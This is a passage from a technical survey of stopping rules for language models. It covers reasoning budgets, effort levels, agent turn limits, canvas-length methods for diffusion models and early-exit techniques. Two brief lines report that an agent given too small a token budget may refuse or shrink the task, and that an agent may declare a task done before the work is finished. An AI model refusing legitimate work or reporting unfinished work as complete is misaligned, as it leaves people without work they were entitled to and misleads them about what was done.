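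These experiments were also small, and for models other than s1-32B, Wu appended "Wait" to a complete response and sent the conversation back, which is not quite the same as blocking a closing tag. But the main criticism holds, because a curve that rises until the model's natural stopping point shows that interruption is harmful. Only the part beyond that point can show that extra reasoning helps, and in *s1* that evidence comes from two test problems.

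Longer reasoning traces can even be less accurate. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled repeatedly until a trace was shorter than a chosen limit, and accuracy fell as the limit rose. They suggest that in short traces the model often found the right approach immediately, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. A graph of accuracy against length therefore mixes the effect of more reasoning with the difficulty of the attempt.

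Larger tests in translation are also evidence against forced extensions. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, blocked the closing tag once and inserted "wait" in eight general-purpose models. The traces often grew by 100 to 200 tokens, but 55 of the 64 quality scores fell. Raising the token limit didn't help much either, since quality mostly levelled off after about 100 reasoning tokens.

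Models trained for literary translation did produce better translations with a larger budget on the kind of text they had trained on, but only up to about 500 tokens, after which they stopped using the extra tokens. On longer literary documents, the same models kept using more tokens, but quality did not consistently improve. The fact that a model uses its whole budget is therefore poor evidence that it needs that many tokens.

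### Effort levels in commercial models

Companies used to let customers set the maximum number of tokens a model could use for internal reasoning. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documented this setting for Claude. Gemini 2.5 and earlier Google models have a similar setting, and if the customer leaves it blank, the model controls how much it reasons, up to 8,192 tokens, according to Google Cloud.

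Both companies have since moved to named levels. Google introduced a "thinking level" with Gemini 3. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes it as a control on the maximum depth of reasoning. A high level permits long reasoning but doesn't require it, according to AG2, a framework for building agents. Newer Claude models return an error when given a numerical reasoning budget, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*.

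In November 2026, Anthropic's *Effort* listed five effort levels for Claude Fable 5.2, from "low" to "max", with "high" as the default. The company calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget." At lower levels, the model reasons less but still reasons about problems that are difficult enough. OpenAI offers a similar range for its GPT-6.2 models, which use fewer tokens for simple tasks and more for complex ones at every level.

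The model sets the length of its own reasoning within the effort level the customer chooses. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* reports that the software writes this level into the prompt, so it is closer to an instruction to think briefly or at length than to a cap. Muennighoff and colleagues had some success with such general instructions, even though their model couldn't follow a limit in tokens.

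The companies disclose much less about how the level affects the length of the model's reasoning. Their guides don't give a number of tokens for each level or explain how the model was trained to stop. Customers learn afterwards how many reasoning tokens the model used, but OpenAI doesn't show them the raw reasoning, and Anthropic returns a summary or nothing. Customers therefore can't check whether the model had reached its answer long before it stopped.

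Customers can still set a hard cap, which covers the reasoning and the answer together. If a GPT-6.2 model reaches it, OpenAI marks the response as incomplete and gives the cap as the reason. This can happen before the answer begins, so the customer may pay for reasoning and receive no visible text. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Anthropic also reports when a response hits the cap, and advises customers to raise the cap if the reasoning was useful or lower the effort if the reasoning was excessive. Developers can use these reports to measure how often their responses are cut off.

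### Turn limits for agents

An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns, typically calling a tool such as a web search or code editor and using the result in the next turn. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes the usual stopping rule, in which Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. A token cap applies to each request separately, so it can't end a loop that keeps making new requests.

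A turn limit caps the number of turns an agent can take. One AG2 example sets the maximum to two. Together with a cap on tokens per request, a turn limit also bounds the total output, although the bound may be very loose. An agent with 50 turns, one request per turn and a cap of 64,000 tokens per request could generate 3.2 million tokens. Like any other budget, a turn limit may end the run before the work is finished, for example when the agent has edited half of the files it needs to change.

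Some limits are on spending. Avilla (2026) notes in *Budgets* that an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost" and might retry a failing test all night. The article describes a spending limit for Anthropic's hosted agents that pauses a session when the session reaches it. The developer can then raise or remove the limit.

Another approach is to tell the model how much of its budget is left. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide from June 2026, describes a trial feature that shows Claude a running count of the tokens remaining for the whole task, so that it can finish its work or summarise its progress before they run out. The count includes tool results as well as the model's own output. In the guide's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens uses 19,000 over three turns to check a program for security flaws.

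The software doesn't enforce this budget, and Claude may exceed it to complete an action. If Claude sees a budget that is clearly too small, it may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens similar tasks use without a budget, then setting the initial budget near the top of that range.

### The case for budgets

A budget guarantees that generation ends by a set point, such as token 1,000, whatever the model does and however the software picks tokens. The non-monotonic formula from Choi and colleagues also guarantees an end, but possibly far too late to be useful.

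If the software also inserts the closing tag, the model can still answer. Muennighoff and colleagues found that capping reasoning at about 30,000 tokens slightly improved scores on two of three tests, because a model stuck in a loop could then offer its best guess. A trained stopping rule can fail on an unfamiliar question, so it makes sense to keep a budget as a backup.

Budgets also make costs predictable. A company that answers a million questions a day and caps each answer at 2,000 tokens will generate at most two billion tokens a day, even if the questions become harder. An average answer length doesn't guarantee a limit, because harder questions can raise the average.

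Fixed budgets also simplify the server's work. A transformer has to store values in memory for every token in a conversation. If the memory can hold one million tokens, and each request has at most 1,000 tokens of prompt and 4,000 of output, 200 requests will always fit. Without a cap, a few long outputs could take up the space other requests need. For looped models, a fixed number of steps means all the problems in a batch finish together, so the hardware never sits partly idle while the slowest one finishes.

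## Choosing the length before writing in diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model writes by filling in a row of blanks, called the canvas, and the software must set the number of blanks before the model starts writing. Parallel translation systems have the same problem, but they can estimate the length from the source sentence. A question such as "Why is the sky blue?" is less helpful for estimating length because it has good answers of almost any length.

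### Filling in the canvas

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LLaDA, a model with eight billion parameters on which most of the methods below were first tested. It generates an answer as follows:

1. The software places a canvas of, say, 256 blanks after the prompt.
2. The model predicts a token for every blank at once, using the text on both sides.
3. The software keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and leaves the other positions blank.
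4. The model runs again on the updated canvas, and the cycle repeats until no blanks remain.

If the length is set to 256 tokens and the answer needs only 100, LLaDA fills the other 156 positions with end tokens. In training, its developers added end tokens to the shorter example answers in each batch until all had the same length. The model learned to predict these extra tokens like any others, and the software removes them from the finished answer.

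*Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) explains that padding is harmless in ordinary language models because the training loss ignores it. But a diffusion model has to predict the padding, and can also use it as context when predicting the rest of the answer.

### Canvases that are too short or too long

Yang, Jiang and Shao (2026), in *ρ-EOS*, measured how canvas size affects the version of LLaDA trained to follow instructions. These are their results for the school maths problems in GSM8K:

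| Canvas (tokens) | Accuracy | Average answer (tokens) | Share of canvas used | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47.9% | 62 | 97% | 174 |
| 128 | 68.0% | 124 | 97% | 360 |
| 256 | 77.8% | 234 | 91% | 860 |
| 512 | 83.6% | 287 | 56% | 2,458 |
| 1,024 | 83.9% | 283 | 28% | 8,238 |
| 2,048 | 82.7% | 297 | 15% | 30,305 |

A 64-token canvas leaves no room for the working steps before the answer. Beyond 512 tokens, the answers hardly get longer, but each doubling of the canvas more than triples the running time, because every pass covers more positions and a longer canvas usually gets more passes. The largest canvas takes 12 times as long as the 512-token one, and its answers are slightly less accurate.

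Some of the extra space may be useful. *DPad* (2025) argues that blanks after the current text act as a scratchpad, collecting information that the model uses in later layers. But in *CARVE*, Bouhedja, Mohamed and Shang (2026) found that much of the computation on this space was unnecessary in Dream, another diffusion model. Discarding everything after the first end token as soon as it appeared halved the computation without changing the accuracy on any of four benchmarks.

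A longer canvas can make the answer shorter. When Kim and colleagues asked LLaDA for a Python function to compute factorials, it wrote one on a canvas of 128 tokens, but on a canvas of 1,024 it wrote only "Sure," and filled the rest with end tokens. They also fine-tuned LLaDA's base model with end tokens as padding. On a 1,024-token canvas, this model solved 0.9% of a sample of competition maths problems, and its answers averaged 1.4 tokens. When they instead padded with one end token followed by a repeating cycle of seven special padding tokens, the model solved 34.3%.

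*VoidPadding* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. Let $F(m)$ be the share of training answers with at most $m$ tokens. Position $i$ of a padded answer holds an end token whenever the answer has at most $i-1$ tokens. On a blank canvas, a model that matches its training data should therefore give the end token a probability of about $F(i-1)$ at position $i$, and the paper's measurements closely fit this curve. Near the end of a long canvas, this probability is almost one, so the software fills in those end tokens first.

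Once every position from $r$ onwards holds an end token, the answer can have at most $r-1$ tokens. The probability of an end token at an earlier position $i$ then rises to

$$\frac{F(i-1)}{F(r-1)}.$$

Suppose that half of the training answers have fewer than 200 tokens and a quarter have fewer than 100. On a blank canvas, the end token is the most likely choice after about position 200. Once those positions are filled with end tokens, the answer must be under 200 tokens, and half of the training answers that short have fewer than 100. The end token is then the most likely choice after about position 100 too. This can repeat, spreading end tokens towards the start before the model has written any text.

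LLaDA's developers limited this problem by dividing the canvas into blocks and filling them from left to right. With a 512-token canvas, Liu and colleagues measured 76.8% accuracy on GSM8K with 64-token blocks, but 28.4% with a single block.

### DAEDAL

The same end-token probabilities can help set the canvas size. In *Training-Free Variable-Length Denoising for Diffusion Large Language Models*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave LLaDA a canvas of 128 blanks. LLaDA gave the end token a higher probability near the end of the canvas on problems it could solve in that space than on problems it could solve only with a much longer one.

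Their method, DAEDAL, uses this difference to choose a length for each prompt without retraining the model. It first adjusts the blank canvas:

1. Start with 64 blanks and run the model once.
2. Average the end token's probability over the last 32 positions.
3. If the average is below a threshold, add eight blanks and run the model again.
4. Stop when the average reaches the threshold or the canvas reaches its maximum size.

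DAEDAL then fills in the answer, and can still add space while doing so. On each pass, it fills every blank whose prediction is above a confidence threshold. If the model still gives the end token a low probability at the end of the canvas, DAEDAL finds the blank with the least confident prediction and, if that confidence is low enough, replaces the blank with eight new ones, on the theory that the model needs more room at that point.

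On GSM8K, the first stage alone gave 84.1% accuracy, and both stages together gave 85.8%. The second stage alone, starting from 64 blanks, gave 72.3%. Adding blanks in the middle of an answer evidently can't fully make up for starting with far too few.

### ρ-EOS

DAEDAL can only add blanks, so it can't correct a canvas that is too long. ρ-EOS can also remove them. On each pass, it calculates

$$\rho = \frac{\text{blanks where the end token is the likeliest prediction}}{\text{all remaining blanks}}.$$

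The method adds blanks at the end if $\rho$ is below 0.4 and removes some if it is above 0.8. Between these values, the canvas stays the same size. The further $\rho$ is outside this range, the larger the change. For example, if 45 of 50 remaining blanks would become end tokens, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the canvas shrinks.

The ability to shrink helps most when the first guess is too long. When DAEDAL and ρ-EOS both started with 1,024 blanks on GSM8K, they reached the same accuracy, 84.8%. DAEDAL's canvas averaged 1,040 tokens and the test took 5,656 seconds, while ρ-EOS's canvas averaged 667 tokens and the test took 1,809 seconds.

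Yang and colleagues also started both methods from 64 blanks and compared them with six fixed canvases of 64 to 2,048 tokens. For each benchmark, the table shows the accuracy and running time, in seconds, of both methods and the most accurate fixed canvas. MATH500 contains competition maths problems, and MBPP and HumanEval test programming.

| Model | Benchmark | Best fixed canvas | DAEDAL | ρ-EOS |
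|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | GSM8K | 83.9%, 8,238 s | 84.6%, 1,090 s | 84.2%, 823 s |
| | MATH500 | 40.4%, 3,663 s | 40.0%, 2,207 s | 40.6%, 1,968 s |
| | MBPP | 38.8%, 15,172 s | 39.4%, 3,551 s | 40.6%, 2,030 s |
| | HumanEval | 48.2%, 16,046 s | 44.5%, 1,283 s | 43.9%, 593 s |
| LLaDA-1.5 | GSM8K | 84.2%, 30,875 s | 85.1%, 1,056 s | 84.5%, 990 s |
| | MATH500 | 42.8%, 3,616 s | 42.6%, 2,460 s | 41.0%, 637 s |
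| | MBPP | 39.4%, 4,688 s | 38.2%, 4,124 s | 40.8%, 2,565 s |
| | HumanEval | 49.4%, 1,212 s | 43.9%, 743 s | 44.5%, 647 s |

The best fixed canvas was more accurate than both methods on HumanEval with either model, and on MATH500 with LLaDA-1.5. Li and colleagues also found that a fixed canvas beat DAEDAL in both LLaDA-1.5 cases, but by only 1.2 points each. On HumanEval with the original LLaDA, they found DAEDAL slightly more accurate. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so even a four-point gap is about seven problems.

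The comparison favors the fixed canvases on accuracy, because the best of the six could only be picked after seeing the scores. But it favors the adaptive methods on speed, because the most accurate canvas is often much longer than necessary. On MBPP, the original LLaDA with a 512-token canvas scored 38.7% in 1,728 seconds, which is 0.7 points below DAEDAL in half of DAEDAL's time. The adaptive methods also fill every blank that has a sufficiently confident prediction at once, whereas the standard method uses a set number of passes. Some of the adaptive methods' speed may come from filling more blanks per pass rather than from choosing a better length.

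### An expected length from a single pass

Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui (2026), in *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models*, avoid repeated adjustments. They run the model once on a long blank canvas of $T$ positions and record the end token's probability $p_k$ at each position $k$. They treat $p_k$ as a stopping probability, so the chance that the answer continues past position $k$ is

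$$S(k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i), \qquad S(0)=1,$$

and the expected length is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{k=1}^{T} S(k-1).$$

For a canvas of three positions with end-token probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the terms are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. They add up to an expected length of 2.35, which the method rounds up to three. The calculation includes a 4.5% chance that the answer doesn't end within the three positions, in which case its length is counted as three.

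The method assumes that end tokens at different positions are independent given the prompt, which is untrue of padding, where one end token follows another. A more serious problem is that, with padding, $p_k$ is the chance that the answer has ended at $k$ *or earlier*, rather than a stopping probability. The expected length should then be $\sum_{k=1}^{T}(1-p_{k-1})$, with $p_0 = 0$. For the three-position example, this gives 2.4, which is almost the same. But if every length from 1 to 100 is equally likely, so that $p_k = k/100$, the correct average is 50.5, while the survival formula gives about 12.

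The two formulas agree when the prompt largely determines the length, because $p_k$ then jumps from near zero to near one within a few positions. This may be why the method works as well as it does. On GSM8K, it cut the time per problem for LLaDA's base model from 91 seconds with a 1,024-token canvas to 16 seconds, with accuracy of 69.9% before and 70.0% after. Across five benchmarks and two base models, accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points. The method was also faster than DAEDAL on models trained to follow instructions. On MBPP with LLaDA, it took 23 seconds per problem, while DAEDAL took 68 and the fixed canvas took 78, at similar accuracy.

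### SmartCrop and CARVE

*Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware* (Rossi, Cirò and colleagues, 2026) describes SmartCrop, which uses the same product but cuts the canvas at the first position where $1 - S(k)$ reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. In the three-position example, $1 - S(k)$ is 0.1, 0.55 and 0.955, so SmartCrop would keep all three positions with a threshold of 0.9 and two with a threshold of 0.5.

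On GSM8K, SmartCrop halved the computation compared with a 256-token canvas, and accuracy fell from 56.2% to 54.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it saved 98% of the computation compared with a 1,280-token canvas, and accuracy rose from 48.0% to 54.6%. The IFEval result probably reflects the harm done by an oversized canvas as much as the accuracy of the predicted length.

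CARVE starts with half of the maximum canvas and periodically tries adding 16 blanks where the model's predictions are least certain. It runs the model with and without the new blanks, and keeps them only if the predictions for the existing blanks hardly change. This tests whether the extra space is disruptive but doesn't check whether the answer needs it.

CARVE raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.0 points across three models compared with fixed canvases, and used 51% to 85% as much computation. For Dream, the fixed canvas was better on GSM8K (79.5% against 78.5%) and marginally better on MBPP. The computational savings came from discarding everything after the first end token, and doing only that saved slightly more than CARVE did. Letting the canvas grow mattered for accuracy, since a half-size canvas that couldn't grow reduced Dream's average from 58.8% to 53.0%.

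### Answer length or padding

These methods depend on a signal that padding created. Liu and colleagues showed this by training models with a single end token followed by a separate padding token. The padding token replaced the end token as the sign of spare room, and they could use its probability to choose a canvas size.

But a signal learned from padding can still carry information about a particular answer. The end-token probabilities that closely match training lengths are averages over many prompts. A model that predicted every answer's length perfectly would produce the same average curve as one that ignored the prompt, so the match can't distinguish between them.

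There is good evidence that the predicted lengths depend on the type of task. Rossi and colleagues replaced the lengths predicted for IFEval with lengths predicted for other benchmarks, and accuracy fell. But this shows only that the lengths suited IFEval as a whole, not that each one suited its own prompt. Swapping lengths between IFEval prompts would have been a better test of that.

Kobyzev and colleagues came closer to testing whether individual predictions help by giving every problem in a benchmark the average predicted length. Accuracy clearly fell only on BBH, by about three points for both models. BBH is a collection of very different reasoning tasks, so the loss may again reflect differences between tasks. Accuracy also fell by nearly three points on GSM8K, but the margin of error was too large to be sure that individual predictions helped.

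The predicted length can also depend on the size of the blank canvas, which should be irrelevant. Rossi and colleagues found this effect on GSM8K, although predictions were fairly stable on three other benchmarks. The effect may arise because the longest example in each training batch set the size of the canvas, so the size was a clue to the length of the answer.

The signal also becomes unreliable when the end tokens start to spread. Liu and colleagues found that with 256 starting blanks and blocks of the same size, DAEDAL averaged 23.5% over four benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for ρ-EOS and 50.0% for their own method. DAEDAL had scored 50.8% with 64 starting blanks and small blocks.

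DAEDAL's test may not work on models trained with newer methods, because these models are not trained to predict end tokens all the way to the end of a canvas. *Diffusion LLM with Native Variable Generation Lengths* (2025) joins unrelated examples into one long sequence with end tokens between them, so that the token marks only where an answer finishes. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which updates LLaDA, also gives each example a single end token.

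### Thresholds set by hand

DAEDAL has four thresholds: one for the initial canvas size, one for filling a blank, and two for adding blanks later. It also has a fixed window and a fixed number of blanks to add. Li and colleagues tried 32 combinations of thresholds on GSM8K, and all came close to the best fixed canvas or beat it. The window size mattered more. Shrinking it from 32 positions to eight lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 82.9%.

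ρ-EOS is more sensitive to its target range. On GSM8K, a range of 0.4 to 0.8 gave 84.2%, while three symmetrical ranges gave about 82%. Yang and colleagues compared the ranges on the same benchmark that they used for the main results, so the GSM8K score for ρ-EOS may be slightly too high.

SmartCrop needs a cutoff probability. CARVE needs a limit on how much predictions may change and a maximum canvas size for each model and benchmark. For Dream, the maximum was 128 tokens on HumanEval and 512 on MATH500, so the researchers had already supplied a rough estimate of the length. Survival-guided control has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to choose the canvas size for the first pass, and the estimate cannot exceed it.

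## Hand-built stopping signals

DAEDAL and ρ-EOS read a signal from the model, but people set the thresholds that turn the signal into a decision. Developers write many similar stopping rules around trained models. These rules are easy to add because they need little or no training, but each relies on a sign that usually accompanies a finished answer and can also appear when the answer is unfinished.

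### Stop strings, answer markers and completion declarations

A stop string is a sequence of characters that ends the output as soon as the model writes it. Stop strings are especially useful with models that have not been trained to answer one question at a time. If a prompt contains three worked examples and a fourth question, each starting with "Question:", such a model will often answer the fourth question and then invent a fifth. With "Question:" as the stop string, the software ends the output when the model begins the fifth question.

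The software only matches characters. If the stop string is a blank line, a two-paragraph answer loses its second paragraph. If the model starts its invented question with "Problem:" instead of the stop string, the output continues until it reaches its length limit.

An answer marker lets software find the answer. Developers of several reasoning models recommend asking for the final answer to a maths problem inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, took the last box in each output as the answer. When the models reasoned without interruption, they often wrote one box just before the closing tag and another just before the end of the output. Software that stopped at the first box would often cut off the written answer, and would return the wrong result if the model boxed a value and then corrected it.

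An agent typically declares that its task is done by calling a tool with a name like "submit", or by ending its turn without calling any tool. Software can detect this declaration reliably, but the agent can make it before the work is finished. For programming tasks, a developer can have the software run tests at that point and send the agent back to work if any fail. The tests then define completion, so if they cover only half of what the program should do, the agent can stop with the other half missing. If one of the tests is impossible to pass, only a budget will end the run.

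### Convergence tests in looped models

A looped model writes no text between loops, so a stop string has nothing to match. Instead, the software can use a convergence test, calculating the output the model would give after each loop and stopping when that output barely changes from one loop to the next. Unlike the maximum-confidence rule, this test doesn't require running every loop before choosing one.

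*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) tests this on Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn's training varied the number of loops but never taught the model to stop. After each loop $r$, the software compares the new probabilities for the next token, $p_r$, with those from the previous loop. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in one common form is

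$$D_r = \sum_v p_r(v) \log \frac{p_r(v)}{p_{r-1}(v)}.$$

If the divergence is below 0.0005, the software picks a token and moves on to the next one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the probability of one changes from 50% to 51%, the divergence is 0.0002, so the model stops looping. If it changes from 90% to 91%, the divergence is 0.00057, so the model runs another loop.

The number of loops Huginn ran before stopping varied with the subject. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high school mathematics. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Huginn scored 5.56 with the convergence test and 5.63 without it.

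Running fewer loops doesn't always save as much time as expected. The software has to run the output layers after every loop instead of once per token, and tokens that finish early can leave part of the hardware idle. A fixed number of loops is also a strong baseline for adaptive rules. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) compares Huginn's results at different loop counts. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, 16 loops gave 64.7% accuracy and 32 gave 65.2%. In a separate speed test, the model generated 380 tokens per second with 16 loops and 201 with 32. Le and colleagues therefore recommend comparing adaptive rules with the best fixed number of loops, not just with the maximum.

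### What changes when a computation finishes

A convergence test relies on a model settling when it has finished. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this happens on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles. It ran two small looped models, one with attention and one without, for 512 steps instead of their usual 16.

The attention model had solved 59.2% of the puzzles by step 16 and 87.5% by step 512. The other model rose from 74.4% to 91.9% over the same steps. The attention model later solved 283 of the 408 puzzles it had not solved by step 16, typically around step 62, so more than two-thirds of its apparent failures at step 16 were unfinished computations.

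Each model carries two hidden states. The researchers measured how much each state $s$ changed at every step, relative to its size:

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\lVert s_t - s_{t-1} \rVert}{\lVert s_{t-1} \rVert}.$$

At step 16 in the attention model, one state typically changed by 2.5% per step on puzzles the model had already solved and by 76% on puzzles it would solve later. The other state made an unusually large jump at the step when the model solved the puzzle, changing by 88%, up from about 24%. Both states then settled. The model solved 875 puzzles at some point and never lost the solution on 859 of them. It lost the solution on the other 16 but recovered it by step 512.

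The settled states were not stable in every direction. After completion, small disturbances along the path the state was already following usually shrank. In the most sensitive direction, the attention model amplified a disturbance about 27-fold in one step, but such disturbances had mostly disappeared 16 steps later. In the model without attention, they were still nearly twice their original size at that point. Low motion is therefore evidence that a particular run has finished, but not that the state is stable against every disturbance.

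A stopping rule based on motion would let the model continue on most of the puzzles it solves after step 16. But on the 125 puzzles it failed to solve, the attention model never settled, so the rule would still need a step limit. With a limit of 512, those puzzles would take 64,000 steps in total, more than all 875 solved puzzles would take if the model stopped at each solution. Sudoku doesn't need this signal, because a few lines of code can check a completed grid. The signal would be more valuable on tasks without such a check, but the evidence there is thinner, since most of the detailed analysis covers Sudoku.

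### PAR and the "6 of 8" rule

In other tasks, an answer can stay the same for several loops while the computation is far from complete. In the main task in *PAR*, the model gets a list of moves on five boxes, each holding a different item, and must output what one of the boxes holds after the last move. Each move either swaps the contents of two boxes or does nothing. The method trains loop $k$ to give the correct contents after $k$ moves, so the model works through the list one move at a time.

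Six of the ten possible swaps don't involve the box in question, and an eleventh move does nothing. If all eleven moves are equally likely, the correct answer stays the same on 64% of loops. A test that stopped when two successive answers agreed would usually stop within the first few moves.

The researchers instead trained the model to report when it had finished. After each loop, the output layer that gives the answer also gives a probability for "Yes", meaning that the model has carried out every move. The stopping rule that reads this signal is hand-built:

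1. Find a loop where the probability of "Yes" is above 0.5.
2. Look at that loop and the next seven.
3. If the probability is above 0.5 in at least six of the eight, return the answer from the first of them. Otherwise, keep looking.

The models trained on up to 32 moves. The table shows how often they got all five boxes right after 512 moves, sixteen times the longest training length.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy |
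|---|---|
| True number of moves | 93.2% |
| 6 of 8 readings | 92.9% |
| 8 readings in a row | 90.3% |
| A single reading | 77.8% |

Stopping on a single reading works badly because it allows so many chances for a false alarm. Checking all five boxes takes five runs of 512 loops. If only one loop in 10,000 gave a false "Yes", at least one of the five runs would stop early about 23% of the time. Requiring eight readings in a row can make the stop too late, because one low reading just after completion delays it, and by then the model may have lost the answer.

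The model loses the answer because its training always ended at the last move. It learned to carry out the next move, but the loss didn't cover what to do when no moves were left, and the layers keep altering the hidden state anyway. The "Yes" signal stays high for longer than the answer stays correct, so the rule goes back to the first loop in the window.

Which rule works also depends on how the model learned the signal. When the researchers added the signal to an already trained model, the probability of "Yes" rose at completion but faded within two loops, so the "6 of 8" rule failed. A single reading, however, worked about as well as knowing the true number of moves.

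An alternative is to train the model to hold its final answer during extra loops. In one experiment, this training reduced accuracy to below 1% at 512 moves. The researchers attribute the failure to a conflict between advancing the computation and keeping it still. The conflict can be avoided, however, since a version that also varied the position numbers during training averaged 76.9%, with large differences between runs. On chains of table lookups, models trained to hold the answer worked at greater lengths than the standard ones.

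### Making extra steps harmless

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) made two changes to an earlier design to train looped networks that could keep running after they found the answer.

The recall architecture gives the network the original problem again at every step. If $\phi_k$ is the hidden state after $k$ steps and $x$ is the problem, the update changes from $\phi_k = r(\phi_{k-1})$ to

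$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x]),$$

where the brackets mean that the network receives both. Errors in the hidden state can then no longer erase the problem.

Progressive training stops the network from learning behaviour tied to a particular step number. It runs the network for a random number of steps $n$ without learning from them, then for another random number $k$, and trains it to give the right answer at the end. The network learns to make progress from whatever state it is in. When Bansal and colleagues always set $n$ to zero, accuracy on their longest bit strings fell from 97.1% to 90.3%.

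Those strings had 512 bits, compared with 32 in training. For each position, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. It needed about 200 steps, although training had used at most 30. Earlier networks without the changes solved none of these problems. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes were also tested on 59 × 59 ones. Those with both changes solved 97%, those with recall alone solved 83%, and those without recall failed.

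The researchers also replaced the hidden state after 50 steps on one maze with the state from a different maze. The networks with recall returned to the solution of the first maze. When the researchers set the state to zero, the networks solved the maze again. This is strong evidence that the networks were drawn towards a solution and were not just changing too slowly to lose it.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that their networks need no stopping rule, learned or hand-built. This is true in that stopping late no longer spoils the answer, but stopping early still does, so someone has to choose a number of steps large enough for the hardest problem. The researchers used 2,000 steps for 201 × 201 mazes and 20,000 for 801 × 801 mazes. If a system used 20,000 steps for every maze, over 99% of them would be unnecessary on a 9 × 9 maze.

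Their tasks also never require the network to decide when to end a sequence, because the output always has the same dimensions as the input. Reliable settling makes convergence tests much safer, since the main risk left is stopping too early. At least on bit strings, mazes and chess puzzles, the choice of when to stop then mostly affects how much computation the network uses, rather than its accuracy.

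### Agreement between trial answers

The software running a reasoning model often can't tell from an unfinished reasoning trace what the model would answer. To find out, it can insert the tag that closes the reasoning and let the model write a trial answer. If the answer isn't good enough, the software discards it and resumes the trace from the same place.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, took a trial answer after every sentence and stopped the reasoning when a fixed number of successive answers were the same. A related method, Dynasor, takes trial answers at regular intervals.

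Liu and Wang first looked at complete traces to find where the answer stopped changing. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this was often close to the start on factual questions, about 80% of the way through on two sets of maths problems, and about 90% of the way through on harder maths and science. The reasoning after that point was unnecessary, but this is clear only in hindsight, because a rule that runs during the reasoning can check whether the last few answers agree but not whether the next one will.

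As a model keeps reasoning, its answer can change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ended reasoning traces at random points and found that these changes happened more often than their estimate of random variation could explain.

### DEER and the cost of checking

DEER uses confidence instead of agreement, so it can stop after a single trial answer. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", which often begins a new line of thought, the software takes a trial answer. It then averages the probability of the most likely token at each position in that answer, according to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025). If the average is above a threshold, the software closes the trace; otherwise, the reasoning continues.

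An average can hide one doubtful token. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one digit has a probability of 0.6, the average is still 0.95.

Across 11 models and 10 benchmarks, DEER shortened reasoning by 19% to 80% on average and slightly improved accuracy. But the confidence threshold alone was not enough for Qwen3 models, which were too confident in their trial answers. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), DEER therefore also required these models to produce a closing tag themselves after the trial answer. On a set of maths problems, this second condition alone, which relies on a stopping signal the model learned in training, gave higher accuracy than the confidence threshold alone.

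The checks also cost tokens. Suppose the full trace would have $T$ tokens, the rule stops it after $t$, and it makes $m$ checks of $v$ tokens each. If the final answer has $a$ tokens after an early stop and $a_0$ after full reasoning, the rule saves tokens only when

$$T - t > mv + (a - a_0).$$

Frequent checks can use more tokens than they save. For example, if a rule takes a 15-token trial answer after every sentence and stops a 2,000-token trace after 60 sentences and 1,200 tokens, it saves 800 tokens but uses 900 on checks. Checking less often uses far fewer tokens. *SABER* (2026), which tests short continuations at turning points in the reasoning, reports that its checks amount to 3.8% of the reasoning on average. Response time fell from 194 seconds to 100.

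Short checks suit questions with short answers. A trial answer to a programming task may be thousands of tokens long, and two correct programs are difficult to compare because they may look completely different. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten early-stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks, counting the tokens used for checks and final answers. No method was consistently best, and the methods performed particularly poorly on programming and factual accuracy.

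Generating fewer tokens may not save time. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) points out that each check is an extra call to the model, and the delay this adds depends on the software that runs the model.

### Reasoning that continues after a forced closing tag

The term $a - a_0$ can be large because a model may keep reasoning in its answer. Koh and colleagues detected this by looking for a second closing tag after the one the software inserted. The table shows how often this second tag appeared, averaged over five benchmarks.

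| Model | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The two 14-billion-parameter models behaved very differently, so size can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that training methods matter too.

In a closer look at R1-Distill-14B with DEER on maths problems, a second tag never appeared when the model had closed the trace by itself. A second tag was rare when DEER removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared about 40% of the time when DEER removed more than nine-tenths. It also appeared when the software closed the trace at a token limit, as in budget forcing.

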